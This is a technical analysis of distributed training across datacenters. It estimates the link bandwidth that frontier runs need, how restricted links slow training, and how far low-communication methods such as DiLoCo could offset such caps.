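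It is better to combine the gradients inside each site first, so that only one combined gradient has to leave. If a thousand GPUs at different sites formed the ring instead, passing partial sums directly to one another, the data could cross the long link many times, and each crossing would add delay.

### Would a pipeline need less?

A developer could instead split the model's layers between sites. Li and colleagues give formulas for the traffic of both methods. In a pipeline, each transfer between chips that hold neighboring parts of the model is roughly

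2 × (H / TP) × (S / CP) × m

where H is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, S is the number of tokens in a piece of text, and m is the number of pieces in a microbatch, one of the small batches that the developer feeds through the pipeline in turn. TP and CP are the numbers of chips that share each layer and each piece of text. The number of these transfers per step is the number of microbatches times the number of model chunks, the blocks of layers that a group of chips computes in one go.

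With data parallelism, each layer exchanges roughly

(4 × H² + 3 × H × F) / TP

in a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, and

(4 × H² + 3 × H × F_e × E / EP) / TP

in a mixture-of-experts model. F is the width of the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. F_e is the width of one expert, E is the number of experts, and EP is the number of chips that share them.

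Pipeline traffic therefore grows with the number of microbatches and chunks, and data-parallel traffic grows with the number of parameters. The number of experts, E, appears only in the data-parallel formula, so adding experts increases data-parallel traffic but not pipeline traffic.

The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section had a gradient of 140 GB and, with a batch of 7 million tokens, pipeline traffic of about 115 GB in each direction. If the developer added experts until the model had 560 billion parameters, while still using 70 billion for each token, the gradient would grow to 1,120 GB and the pipeline traffic would stay the same.

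As a rough rule, for a model split once between two sites, a pipeline moves less data than data parallelism when the number of parameters is greater than the number of tokens in the batch times H. Epoch AI's model uses only one in 18 of its parameters for each token, which favors a pipeline, but its large batch favors data parallelism. With 72 trillion parameters and 1.1 billion tokens, the two methods move the same amount of data when H is about 65,000. Epoch AI doesn't specify H. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger design with 28 trillion active parameters, and scaling it down suggests an H of about 40,000.

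A pipeline would then move roughly 60% as much data as data parallelism. This saving is modest, and pipelines are more sensitive to delays and lost packets, so Epoch AI's choice of data parallelism looks reasonable even though the model is a mixture of experts. With smaller batches, the pipeline would have a much larger advantage.

### How well do Epoch AI's assumptions hold up?

The batch size is the least certain number in the example because it is extrapolated from much smaller runs. One of Bergsma and colleagues' larger runs trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's dataset is 20,000 times as large. Bergsma and colleagues' estimates of the exponent for batch size growth range from about 0.46 to 0.53, depending on which experiments they include, and this difference alone changes the extrapolated batch size by a factor of nearly two.

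Zhang and colleagues measured the critical batch size with a different setup and defined it more strictly, as the size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum. Their formula, which Bergsma and colleagues quote, is 22.91 × D^0.47. For 2,000 trillion tokens it gives about 360 million. Bergsma and colleagues' formula puts the 20% point at a fifth of the critical size as they define it, or 220 million, so the two studies agree fairly well.

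The next table shows how the required bandwidth changes with the batch size, assuming the chips process tokens at the same rate and the sites still spend 5% of each step on the exchange.

| Batch size (tokens) | Basis | Step | 5% allowance | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | Epoch AI's extrapolation | 4.8 s | 240 ms | 5.3 Pbps |
| 360 million | Zhang and colleagues' formula | 1.5 s | 77 ms | 22 Pbps |
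| 63 million | Largest batch for DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 s | 14 ms | No bandwidth is enough |

In the last row, light takes longer to go around the ring than the allowance, so distance becomes the limit when steps are short. This is an extreme case, since a run of this size could use much larger batches than DeepSeek-V3 did. But Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent models at tens of millions of tokens, so batches of a billion are well outside current practice.

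The 5% allowance also leaves out a larger loss, the extra data that large batches require. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data, so Epoch AI's 2,000 trillion tokens would produce a model about as good as small batches could produce with 1,000 trillion. A single campus with a fast enough internal network could use batches a fifth as large and reach the same quality with about 40% less computing. Slow links can therefore increase the computing a run needs, even if the chips never sit idle, because they push the developer toward larger batches.

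Some newer evidence suggests that large batches are less wasteful than this. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a training schedule that several leading developers now use, which keeps the size of the updates constant for most of the run. Larger batches needed more data to reach a moderate level of error, as the older theory predicts, but less data to reach a low one. The best batch size also grew as training went on.

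If this held for very large runs, slow links would be less of a problem. However, Zhou and colleagues fitted their formula on models of up to 1 billion parameters and batches of up to 7.5 million tokens, about 150 times smaller than Epoch AI's. They also used the same update size for every batch size. Small batches give noisier gradients and usually work better with smaller updates late in training, so this choice may explain part of the advantage of large batches.

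Epoch AI's other main assumption is that computing stops while the sites exchange gradients, which it acknowledges is pessimistic. Li and colleagues note that chips can send gradients while they compute, so only the first layer's exchange fully delays the next step. If the exchange could take the entire 4.8 seconds, 240 Tbps would be enough, which would require five fiber pairs instead of 120.

A real run can't overlap that much. The chips compute gradients only in the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the computing time. If each replica processed its whole share of the batch at once, the sites would have about 3.2 seconds to send the gradients. They would need about 360 Tbps, close to the 400 Tbps that Microsoft gave for its AI network. But if each replica processed ten microbatches in sequence, no layer's gradient would be final until the last one. The window would shrink to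 about 0.3 seconds, and the required bandwidth would rise to almost 4 Pbps. Depending on how the developer schedules the work, the same model could need between 7 and about 75 fiber pairs.

Gherghescu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about feasibility with a different design. Their design splits 1.67 million GPUs between the east and west coasts of the United States, with a delay of 30 ms each way, to train a dense model with 96 trillion parameters. They estimate that it needs at least 20 Gbps of long-distance capacity per GPU, or about 16 Pbps for the roughly 800,000 GPUs at each site. Each GPU could send 800 Gbps inside its datacenter, so the long-distance link would be oversubscribed 40 to 1.

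The requirement is higher than Epoch AI's mainly because each step is much shorter, with about 0.4 seconds of computing. The gradients use only 4 bits per parameter, which cuts the traffic to a quarter. Sending them at 16 Pbps takes about 24 ms, less than the signal's 30 ms travel time. The paper assumes a network that loses no packets, and it lists new long-distance transport protocols among the requirements for such a run.

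Data exchange between chips inside each site may be a tighter limit than the connections between sites. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled these exchanges and found that they start to leave chips substantially idle above about 10^28 operations in a three-month run. Epoch AI's example is five times larger. They put the limit at about 10^30 if machines have specialized high-bandwidth connections between them. Epoch AI assumes that developers have solved the coordination problems inside each datacenter. If they haven't, a single 10-gigawatt campus would have the same problem, so it is not a disadvantage of spreading the run over 23 sites.

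## How much does a restricted link slow training down?

In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the run loses about 5% of its time with links of 6 Pbps between neighboring sites. With less bandwidth, combining the gradients takes proportionally longer, and the chips spend more of each step waiting. Published tests cover only mild restrictions, so the effect of a deep cut in bandwidth has to be calculated.

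### Cutting the links in Epoch AI's example

The example model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient is 1.15 petabits. Each step takes 4.8 seconds of computing. The table shows how much longer the run would take with slower links. The "no overlap" column assumes the chips stop computing while the sites exchange gradients. The "full overlap" column assumes computing and sending always happen at the same time, which is the best any schedule could do.

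| Link | Time to combine gradients | Slowdown, no overlap | Slowdown, full overlap | Full overlap and larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pbps | 0.2 s | 1.04 | None | Not needed |
| 600 Tbps | 1.9 s | 1.4 | None | Not needed |
| 60 Tbps | 19 s | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 Tbps | 1,152 s | 240 | 240 | 120 |

Without overlap, the 100-day run would take 140 days at 600 Tbps, 500 days at 60 Tbps and about 66 years at 1 Tbps.

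Overlapping communication with computation removes the whole delay at 600 Tbps, but at 60 Tbps the chips finish computing in 4.8 seconds and then wait more than 14 seconds for the rest of the data. Real schedules are a little slower than the table shows, because the gradients become available only during the backward pass.

Larger batches also reduce the slowdown. At 60 Tbps, a developer could make the batch four times as large, so that computing takes as long as sending. By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, the run would then need 38% fewer steps and take 2.5 times as long as the original, instead of 4 times. The chips would never be idle, but they would process 2.5 times as much text to reach the same quality.

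The same formula limits the gain from larger batches. However large the batch, the run still needs at least half as many steps as it did at the critical batch size, and each step has to wait for a full exchange. Sending takes as long as computing at 240 Tbps. At any lower speed, full overlap and the best batch size together only halve the slowdown. At 1 Tbps, the run would still take 33 years and need batches of more than 260 billion tokens, far larger than any size at which researchers have tested the formula.

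A restricted link slows training much less for smaller models. With the same 4.8-second steps and no overlap, a 1 Tbps link would make Llama 4 Behemoth's run 7.7 times as long and Llama 3.1-405B's only 2.4 times as long.

### What Meta measured with less bandwidth

Li and colleagues built a test bed from several clusters of H100s at Meta, connected by an optical system that lets the team change the links between them and insert spools of fiber up to 500 km long. To restrict bandwidth, they switched off 32, 40 or 44 of the 48 links between two clusters. This raised the oversubscription from 1.33:1, the lowest the equipment allowed, to 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1 respectively. The ratios match 64 chips per cluster and 400 Gbps per link, which would mean the slowest setting carried 1.6 Tbps.

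On this test bed, Li and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters on 128 chips. Splitting the model between the clusters as a pipeline was faster than data parallelism once oversubscription passed 4 to 1, and 49.4% faster at 16 to 1 with 128 experts. The researchers also wrote a program that searches for the best way to divide the work. With the clusters 10 km apart and oversubscription at 16 to 1, the layout it found ran 2.19 times as fast as the one Meta's engineers had tuned by hand for production.

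They tested a dense model with 17 billion parameters on a separate research cluster of 64 H100s. They emulated two buildings by using software to limit the bandwidth between two halves of the cluster, so the test included no real distance. Data parallelism and the pipeline performed about equally up to 4 to 1, and at 16 to 1 data parallelism was 28.47% faster. In their charts, data parallelism's slowdown at 16 to 1 is below 25%. Adding up the gradients inside each half first saved another 6.83%.

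When Li and colleagues halved the batch for the dense model, the pipeline caught up with data parallelism, and with still smaller batches it was faster. A developer with a slow link can therefore recover much of the lost speed by rearranging the work, so a test that keeps the old layout will overstate the slowdown.

Even 16 to 1 is a mild restriction for models this small. The dense model's gradient is 272 gigabits, which would take about a third of a second to cross between the two halves at 25 Gbps per chip, while the computing in each step would take nearly 8 seconds at 30% of nominal speed. In Epoch AI's example, a 60 Tbps link would leave even the smallest site with an oversubscription of about 370 to 1, far beyond anything Li and colleagues tried.

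To study larger runs, they used Meta's network simulator, which follows individual packets. They simulated training a dense model on 100,000 chips in several buildings and raised the oversubscription between buildings to four times that of one of Meta's existing regions. Training steps took less than 10% longer, whether the buildings used data parallelism or a pipeline. Mixture-of-experts models with data parallelism slowed down more, as they had on the test bed.

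### Why distance alone does little harm

The strongest evidence on distance comes from Nvidia, which trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs, first at a single site near Chicago and then with the GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 km apart, and a signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back. That is about twice as long as 1,000 km of fiber requires, so the cable probably took a longer route. Nvidia reports that the split run reached over 96% of the single-site speed. The chips achieved 49% of their nominal speed, compared with 51% at one site.

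Nvidia's software combined the gradients inside each site first, then cut the long-distance transfers into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

Nvidia did not publish the link's bandwidth, which makes the result much less useful for judging a link cap. The size of the gradient, 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per parameter, gives a rough range. If each step took 4.8 seconds, as in Epoch AI's example, and the sites could send throughout the backward pass, 1.7 Tbps would have been enough. If sending did not overlap with computation, fitting the exchange into the lost 4% would have required about 28 Tbps. Nvidia also ran the test itself, on software it wants developers to adopt, and used less than a thirtieth as many chips as Meta's Llama 4 run.

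A simulation by researchers at Corning, a fiber manufacturer, reached a very different result. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated two datacenters with 8,192 GPUs in total, training a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Training was about 26 times slower at 1,000 km than at 0.3 km with H100s, and about 4 times slower with the older, slower A100s. Doubling the link from 800 Gbps to 1.6 Tbps, tested with 256 GPUs, improved the overlap between computation and communication by at most 0.66%. The paper promotes hollow-core fiber, in which light travels about 50% faster than in glass. Using this fiber reduced the H100 slowdown from 26 to 17 times.

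The difference probably comes from how the simulated chips exchange data. In the Corning simulation, the sites synchronize each layer of the model separately, and the link delays every exchange. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if the exchanges ran one after another and each needed a 10-millisecond round trip, they would add about a second to every step. That would make training 26 times slower only if the computing in each step took about 40 milliseconds. In a run with 4.8-second steps, it would add about 20%. Grouping several layers into one exchange would reduce the added time further, but Papavasileiou and colleagues leave that to future work.

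Latency also slowed training in one of Li and colleagues' simulations, where each data-parallel group had 1,024 chips that exchanged data 62 times per step. With so many chips in the ring, each transfer carried only a small piece of data, so latency took up most of the time. Raising it from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the delay over 200 km of fiber, made steps several times longer.

In their simulation of the production run on 100,000 chips, the same increase in latency lengthened steps by only 7% with data parallelism and 10% with a pipeline. Developers can usually choose the better arrangement. Nvidia's *NCCL Deep Dive* describes how its communication library orders the chips so that a ring covering two datacenters crosses between them only twice, however many chips it contains.

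Li and colleagues also used the fiber spools to time individual exchanges at up to 500 km, without training a model. The time generally grew linearly with distance, and large transfers used the link much more efficiently than small ones. The exception was a 2-gigabyte all-reduce among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. Longer distances require more engineering, but the slowdown is modest once developers have done that work.

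### How much do lost packets slow training?

Packet loss and distance make each other worse, because replacing a lost packet takes at least one round trip. Li and colleagues simulated both for the dense run on 100,000 chips. With 50 microseconds of latency, losing up to 0.2% of packets changed the length of a step by less than 4%. The table shows the effect of raising the latency to 1,000 microseconds, with and without loss. Each figure compares the length of a step with that at 50 microseconds and the same loss rate.

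| Method between buildings | No loss | 0.02% of packets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Pipeline | 1.10 | 1.93 |

The pipeline slows down more because it is sensitive to delay. In the simulation, the sender resends a lost packet and everything it sent afterwards. Newer equipment can resend only the missing packets, so these slowdowns are probably near the upper end for that loss rate.

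Loss rates can be much higher than 0.02% for short periods. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) simulates data arriving from a distant site while the local chips are exchanging data. The local traffic has priority, so the incoming packets pile up in a switch until its memory overflows. The sender learns of the problem milliseconds later, after sending far more data than the switch can hold.

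In an example from Scazzariello and colleagues, a 250-megabyte transfer over a link with a 5-millisecond delay reached a switch at the same time as a 4-gigabyte local exchange. The switch dropped about 91% of the transfer, which took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. Adding enough memory to the switches to prevent this would be expensive, because a single 400 Gbps connection over that distance needs about 500 megabytes. The researchers instead had the switches divert packets to separate buffers in the receiving datacenter, which release them when the local traffic subsides. In simulations of realistic training, this shortened a step by up to about 5%, so even very heavy losses in short bursts had slowed the run only slightly.

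Commercial equipment addresses the same problem. *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* reports that Nvidia's long-distance network carried up to 1.9 times as much all-reduce traffic as ordinary Ethernet between sites 10 km apart. Nvidia made the comparison itself and did not name the competing equipment, but the result suggests that poor traffic management can waste nearly half of a link's capacity.

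A developer could also choose not to replace the lost data. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps on 64 accelerators while randomly dropping some of the data they exchanged. With 20% missing, the model's error on new text was 1.1% higher than with none missing, and with 40% missing it was 2.7% higher. Developers of frontier models use a lot of extra computing to lower the error by even 1%, and a short run on a small model can't show whether the damage would build up over months.

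### How deep a cut would make a developer give up?

Limited bandwidth slows synchronous training more than distance or packet loss does. Developers can deal with delay by exchanging data in fewer, larger pieces, and with packet loss by using buffers, redundant data and better equipment. But if every step needs the full gradient from every site, the link has to carry it. Compressing the gradient helps only up to a point, since even the 4-bit format in Gherghescu and colleagues' design would require a quarter of the bandwidth calculated here.

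Developers avoid even mild restrictions when they can. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that Meta lowered the oversubscription between zones of its network from 7:1, which it had used for Llama 3, to 2.8:1, and also used 2.8:1 between buildings. But Meta trained Llama 3 at 7:1, so its preference for faster links doesn't show how slow a link would have to be before it stopped trying to train across it.

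Linking sites is worthwhile only if the linked run is faster than one site training alone. Without any slowdown, 23 equal sites train 23 times as fast as one, so the advantage disappears when the link slows training by a factor of 23. In Epoch AI's example, this happens when bandwidth falls to about 11 Tbps without overlap, or about 5 Tbps with full overlap and the best batch size. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, because a single site can use smaller batches and so needs less text. With only two equal sites, a slowdown of 2 removes the advantage, and the threshold rises to between 80 and 240 Tbps.

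The developer of a 23-site run would probably give up much sooner because the run would take too long. One of the 23 sites would need more than six years to finish the run alone, so a linked run that was barely faster would produce a model long out of date. If the developer would accept 200 days instead of 100, the links would again have to carry 80 to 240 Tbps, depending on overlap and batch size. That is 25 to 75 times less than Epoch AI's 6 Pbps and takes only two to five fiber pairs.

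A cap would have to be as low as 0.45 to 1.35 Tbps to double the length of a run like Llama 3.1-405B's, again assuming 4.8-second steps. Below these speeds, a developer who still wanted to use all the sites would have to let them train separately for several steps at a time instead of combining gradients at every step.

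## Can low-communication training make up for slow links?

Low-communication training lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. It can cut the traffic between sites by a factor of several hundred, so a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B could in principle train over links of a few gigabits per second. In most published tests on models of up to about 10 billion parameters, it worked nearly as well as synchronous training. The largest run to use such methods over the internet trained a 72-billion-parameter model, using about a thousandth of the computing used for Grok 4.

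### How DiLoCo works

Most of this research builds on *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind whose name is short for "distributed low-communication". The method works as follows:

1. All M sites start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using the usual update rule. Site m ends up with the parameters θ_m.
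3. Each site calculates its net change, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m, and sends it to the others.
4. The sites average the net changes into Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M and use this average to update the shared parameters.
5. Every site continues from the new shared parameters.

The update in step 4 is called the outer update. One common way to write it is

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

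where η sets the size of the update and v is a running total of past changes, in which older changes count for less. The number μ, often 0.9, determines how quickly they fade. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the new parameters are simply the average of the sites' parameters. Douillard and colleagues tried updates without the running total, and they performed poorly.

DiLoCo sends one net change in the parameters every H steps, instead of a gradient at every step as in synchronous training. The net change is the same size as a gradient, with one number per parameter, so traffic falls by a factor of H.

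In the main experiment, eight replicas trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged their changes to its weights every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a synchronous run that used the same amount of data and time. The synchronous run used batches eight times as large as normal, which may have held it back. A third run used normal batches and made eight times as many updates in sequence. It reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

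Exchanging changes less often does some harm. When the researchers raised H from 50 to 1,000, perplexity rose by 2.9%.

### Spreading out and compressing the traffic

The original version of DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends each update all at once while the chips wait. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, 100 steps take 480 seconds of computing, and sending the 1.15-petabit change over a 1 Tbps link takes another 1,152 seconds. The run therefore takes 3.4 times as long as it would with instant exchanges. That is much better than the factor of 240 for synchronous training without overlap, but it is still a large slowdown.

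Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to deal with this:

- The sites divide the model into fragments and exchange them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the first goes out at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on.
- The chips continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined fragment arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own newer version.
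- Each number in the net change takes only 4 bits. Sites add the numbers up at 32 bits, so that rounding errors don't accumulate.

If Epoch AI's model were split into 100 equal fragments, one would be sent at every step. Each would be 2.9 terabits and take 2.9 seconds to send at 1 Tbps, less than the 4.8 seconds of computing in a step, so the link would not slow the chips. The same link would make the synchronous run at least 120 times as long.

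If the sites can send data all the time, the bandwidth they need is

bandwidth = (bits per parameter × N) / (H × step time)

where N is the number of parameters. The table applies this to three models from earlier sections, with steps of 4.8 seconds.

| Model | Parameters | Every step, 16 bits | Every 24 steps, 4 bits | Every 100 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 1.35 Tbps | 14 Gbps | 3.4 Gbps |
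| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 trillion | 6.7 Tbps | 69 Gbps | 17 Gbps |
| Epoch AI's example | 72 trillion | 240 Tbps | 2.5 Tbps | 0.6 Tbps |

A single 800 Gbps wavelength could carry the traffic in the bottom right cell. A cap that would double the length of a synchronous run would therefore have to be hundreds of times lower to double the length of a run using these methods.

The table shows only how fast the data could move. Nobody has published a test of whether models this large would be any good if trained this way. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with two replicas. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, they found that 1 to 5 Gbps was enough to keep chips computing 95% of the time, while synchronous training needed 100 to 300 Gbps. Their simulator counted only the bandwidth between datacenters.

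The combination may also be fragile. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using only the overlap between computing and sending, without the fragments. Training diverged, meaning the error grew out of control, after about 900 steps with five steps of overlap and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The researchers concluded that the fragments are crucial for stability, so developers may not be able to choose freely among the three changes.

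### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

In both versions of DiLoCo, a slow or broken site holds up all the others. Google removed this dependence in April 2026 with a system described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026). Each group of chips, called a learner, trains without waiting for the rest. A separate program called the syncer holds the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors rather than accelerators.

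The team divided the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. At every step, the syncer collects one fragment from the learners, averages their versions, applies the outer update and sends the result back, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. The syncer can proceed once one learner has sent its version, but it waits up to one step for the others. Learners that have processed more text get more weight in the average.

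The grace period let the system use all of its computing time without lowering the model's score. In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added further variation in speed. When the syncer waited for every learner, 84% of the computing time was useful, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks. When it waited for only one learner, all of the time was useful, but the score dropped to 51.4. With the grace period, all of the time was useful and the score was 55.3.

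The best-known result is that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps where synchronous training needs 198 Gbps. Both numbers come from a simulation of eight datacenters training a model with 5 billion parameters, with steps of one second and chips that compute 95% of the time. Sending fragments infrequently and overlapping the transfers with computing cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 60, to 3.3 Gbps, and 4-bit compression cuts it by another factor of 4.

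These numbers would be much higher for a frontier model. Epoch AI's example has 14,400 times as many parameters, and its steps are 4.8 times as long, so 0.84 Gbps becomes 2.5 Tbps. This matches the figure in the table above for an exchange every 24 steps.

The team also ran a real test, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), reports that the links carried 2 to 5 Gbps and that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronous methods. But the team's paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the synchronous run, as a developer would for a serious one. A more useful result is that the spread-out run was about as fast as the same system with all its learners in one datacenter.

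Google developed the system mainly to cope with hardware failures. The announcement compares 88% useful time for Decoupled DiLoCo with 27% for synchronous training in a simulation with frequent failures. The 27% matches the paper's figure for a synchronous run that must stop whenever a chip fails. A run that can continue on the remaining chips, as Google's Gemini 2.5 run did, would reach 58%. All three figures assume 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, but the team used only on the order of a thousand real chips.

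Even the smaller advantage, 88% against 58%, would give developers a reason to adopt the method where links are fast and there are no caps. Douillard writes that tight synchronization is still highly effective for today's leading models, and presents the new method as one for future generations of models.

### What separate training costs in quality

Replicas that train separately drift apart because each trains on different text and changes its weights differently. When the sites average these changes, much of each one cancels out. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the changes from different learners are almost perpendicular. The average of M perpendicular changes of equal length is 1/√M as long as each one, which is 35% for eight learners and 25% for 16.

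To correct for this, the team averaged the lengths and the directions of the changes separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average vision score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 the same model scored with eight learners. The team describes the quality at 16 learners as slightly degraded and expects larger models and more text to reduce the problem.

The most systematic evidence on drift comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of many sizes with different numbers of replicas, which exchanged changes every 30 steps. Runs of the same model size used the same amount of text. The table shows how much higher or lower the error on new text was than with synchronous training.

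| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The error rises with the number of replicas and falls with model size. Even a single replica does slightly better than ordinary training because of the outer update. Charles and colleagues used the trend to predict that two replicas would beat synchronous training at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and confirmed this by training those models.

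A developer with eight replicas would need roughly a quarter more computing to make up for the 1.1% higher error and match synchronous training at 2.4 billion parameters. This estimate is based on the study's 1.3-billion and 2.4-billion-parameter models, between which the error fell by about 5.4% while the computing rose 3.4-fold. The penalty appears to shrink as models grow. If that trend continued to trillions of parameters, the penalty might disappear, but that would mean extrapolating to models several hundred times larger than the largest in the study.

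A run over 23 sites would also have more replicas than these tests, and the 2023 experiments give some reason for concern. Each extra replica processed extra text, so adding replicas should have produced a better model. Going from one replica to eight helped considerably, but going from 16 to 64 changed perplexity by less than half a percent, and made it slightly worse when each site trained on a different kind of text. These results may not carry over to a larger run, because the model had only 150 million parameters and the replicas trained alone for 500 steps at a time.

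Not everyone has reproduced the good results. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), which used a small open-source training kit, found that its version of DiLoCo did worse than synchronous training. The team's own 9-billion-parameter models did about as well as synchronous ones, scoring 68.0 against 67.8 on text and 55.3 against 56.2 on images, and they also kept up after fine-tuning. The team concludes that fine-tuning doesn't fix a model that came out of pretraining worse.

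Compression also has a limit. The error of the team's 2-billion-parameter model was 0.09% higher with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, 32% higher with 2-bit numbers, and 83% higher with 1-bit numbers.

### Every replica needs the whole model

DiLoCo normally keeps at least one replica at each site, so every site must have enough memory for the whole model. It also needs more memory than ordinary training because each replica stores the shared parameters and the running total of the outer update in addition to its own parameters and optimizer state. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at 66%. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this increase by keeping the additional data in the host computers' memory and loading one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the remaining increase is about 2%.

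This requirement matters much more under a low cap than a high one. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section needed about 980 GB of memory for training, or 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a replica of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of about 12,600 H100s, well under a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 16 H100s has 1,280 GB, enough for about 90 billion parameters.

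A developer under the lower cap could split a larger model among groups of sites, with each group running it as a pipeline, but the sites in a group would have to exchange data at every step. The cap would limit the model's size more than the number of sites that could work on it.

### How large are the biggest runs?

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of these ideas over the public internet, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants took part at some point, joining and leaving as they liked, and a cryptocurrency network paid them for their contributions. Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The system combined the work of up to 20 participants at a time, and 16.9 on average.

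Every participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent a compressed version of the net change to its parameters. The compression kept only the 64 largest numbers in each block of 4,096, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That comes to 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than the usual 32. Each participant saved whatever it had left out and added most of it to the next round's change before compressing again, so that small but persistent corrections eventually got through.

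A compressed change was about 2 GB, but each participant had to download the changes of all the others. With 20 participants, that came to 38 GB per round, or a little over 4 bits per parameter. The heavy compression therefore greatly reduced uploads, but downloads were still large and would grow with each additional participant.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing. These numbers are inconsistent, because downloading 38 GB at 500 megabits per second takes about ten minutes. They would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second. The download speed would then be 4 Gbps, which a business connection can still provide but is eight times what the paper states. If the lower speed were right, the chips would have been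 idle for more than a third of the time.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with LLM360 K2, a model of similar size trained in a conventional datacenter on somewhat more text. Covenant-72B did better on three of seven benchmarks and worse on the other four. The two models used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 4.8 × 10^23 operations for Covenant-72B. The next table gives estimates from the same rule for two earlier training runs over the internet, which Lidin and colleagues use for comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

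| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Relative to Covenant-72B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.6 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | Over 15 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 80 | Not compared |
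| Grok 4 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 5 × 10^26 | 1,040 | Not compared |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers on up to 112 H100s, which spent 82% of their time computing. Consilience instead exchanged compressed data at every step. Consilience's score shows that a large run can finish without producing a good model, so operation counts alone overstate how far training over the internet had come before Covenant-72B.

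In December 2025, Epoch AI surveyed training over the internet and estimated that the computing used in the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close.

I would treat this estimate with caution because growth from a tiny starting point is usually fast at first, and this growth seems to have slowed since. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, described about 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier, although two runs are too few to establish a trend.

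The gap also has less to do with the method than with money. Covenant-72B ran on roughly 160 GPUs at a time because that was what volunteers and paid participants offered. A large developer with several capped sites would have far more chips, and probably private fiber rather than internet connections. It would lack evidence that DiLoCo still works with trillions of parameters and tens of thousands of chips per replica, but a per-site cap would give it a strong reason to test this.

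### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

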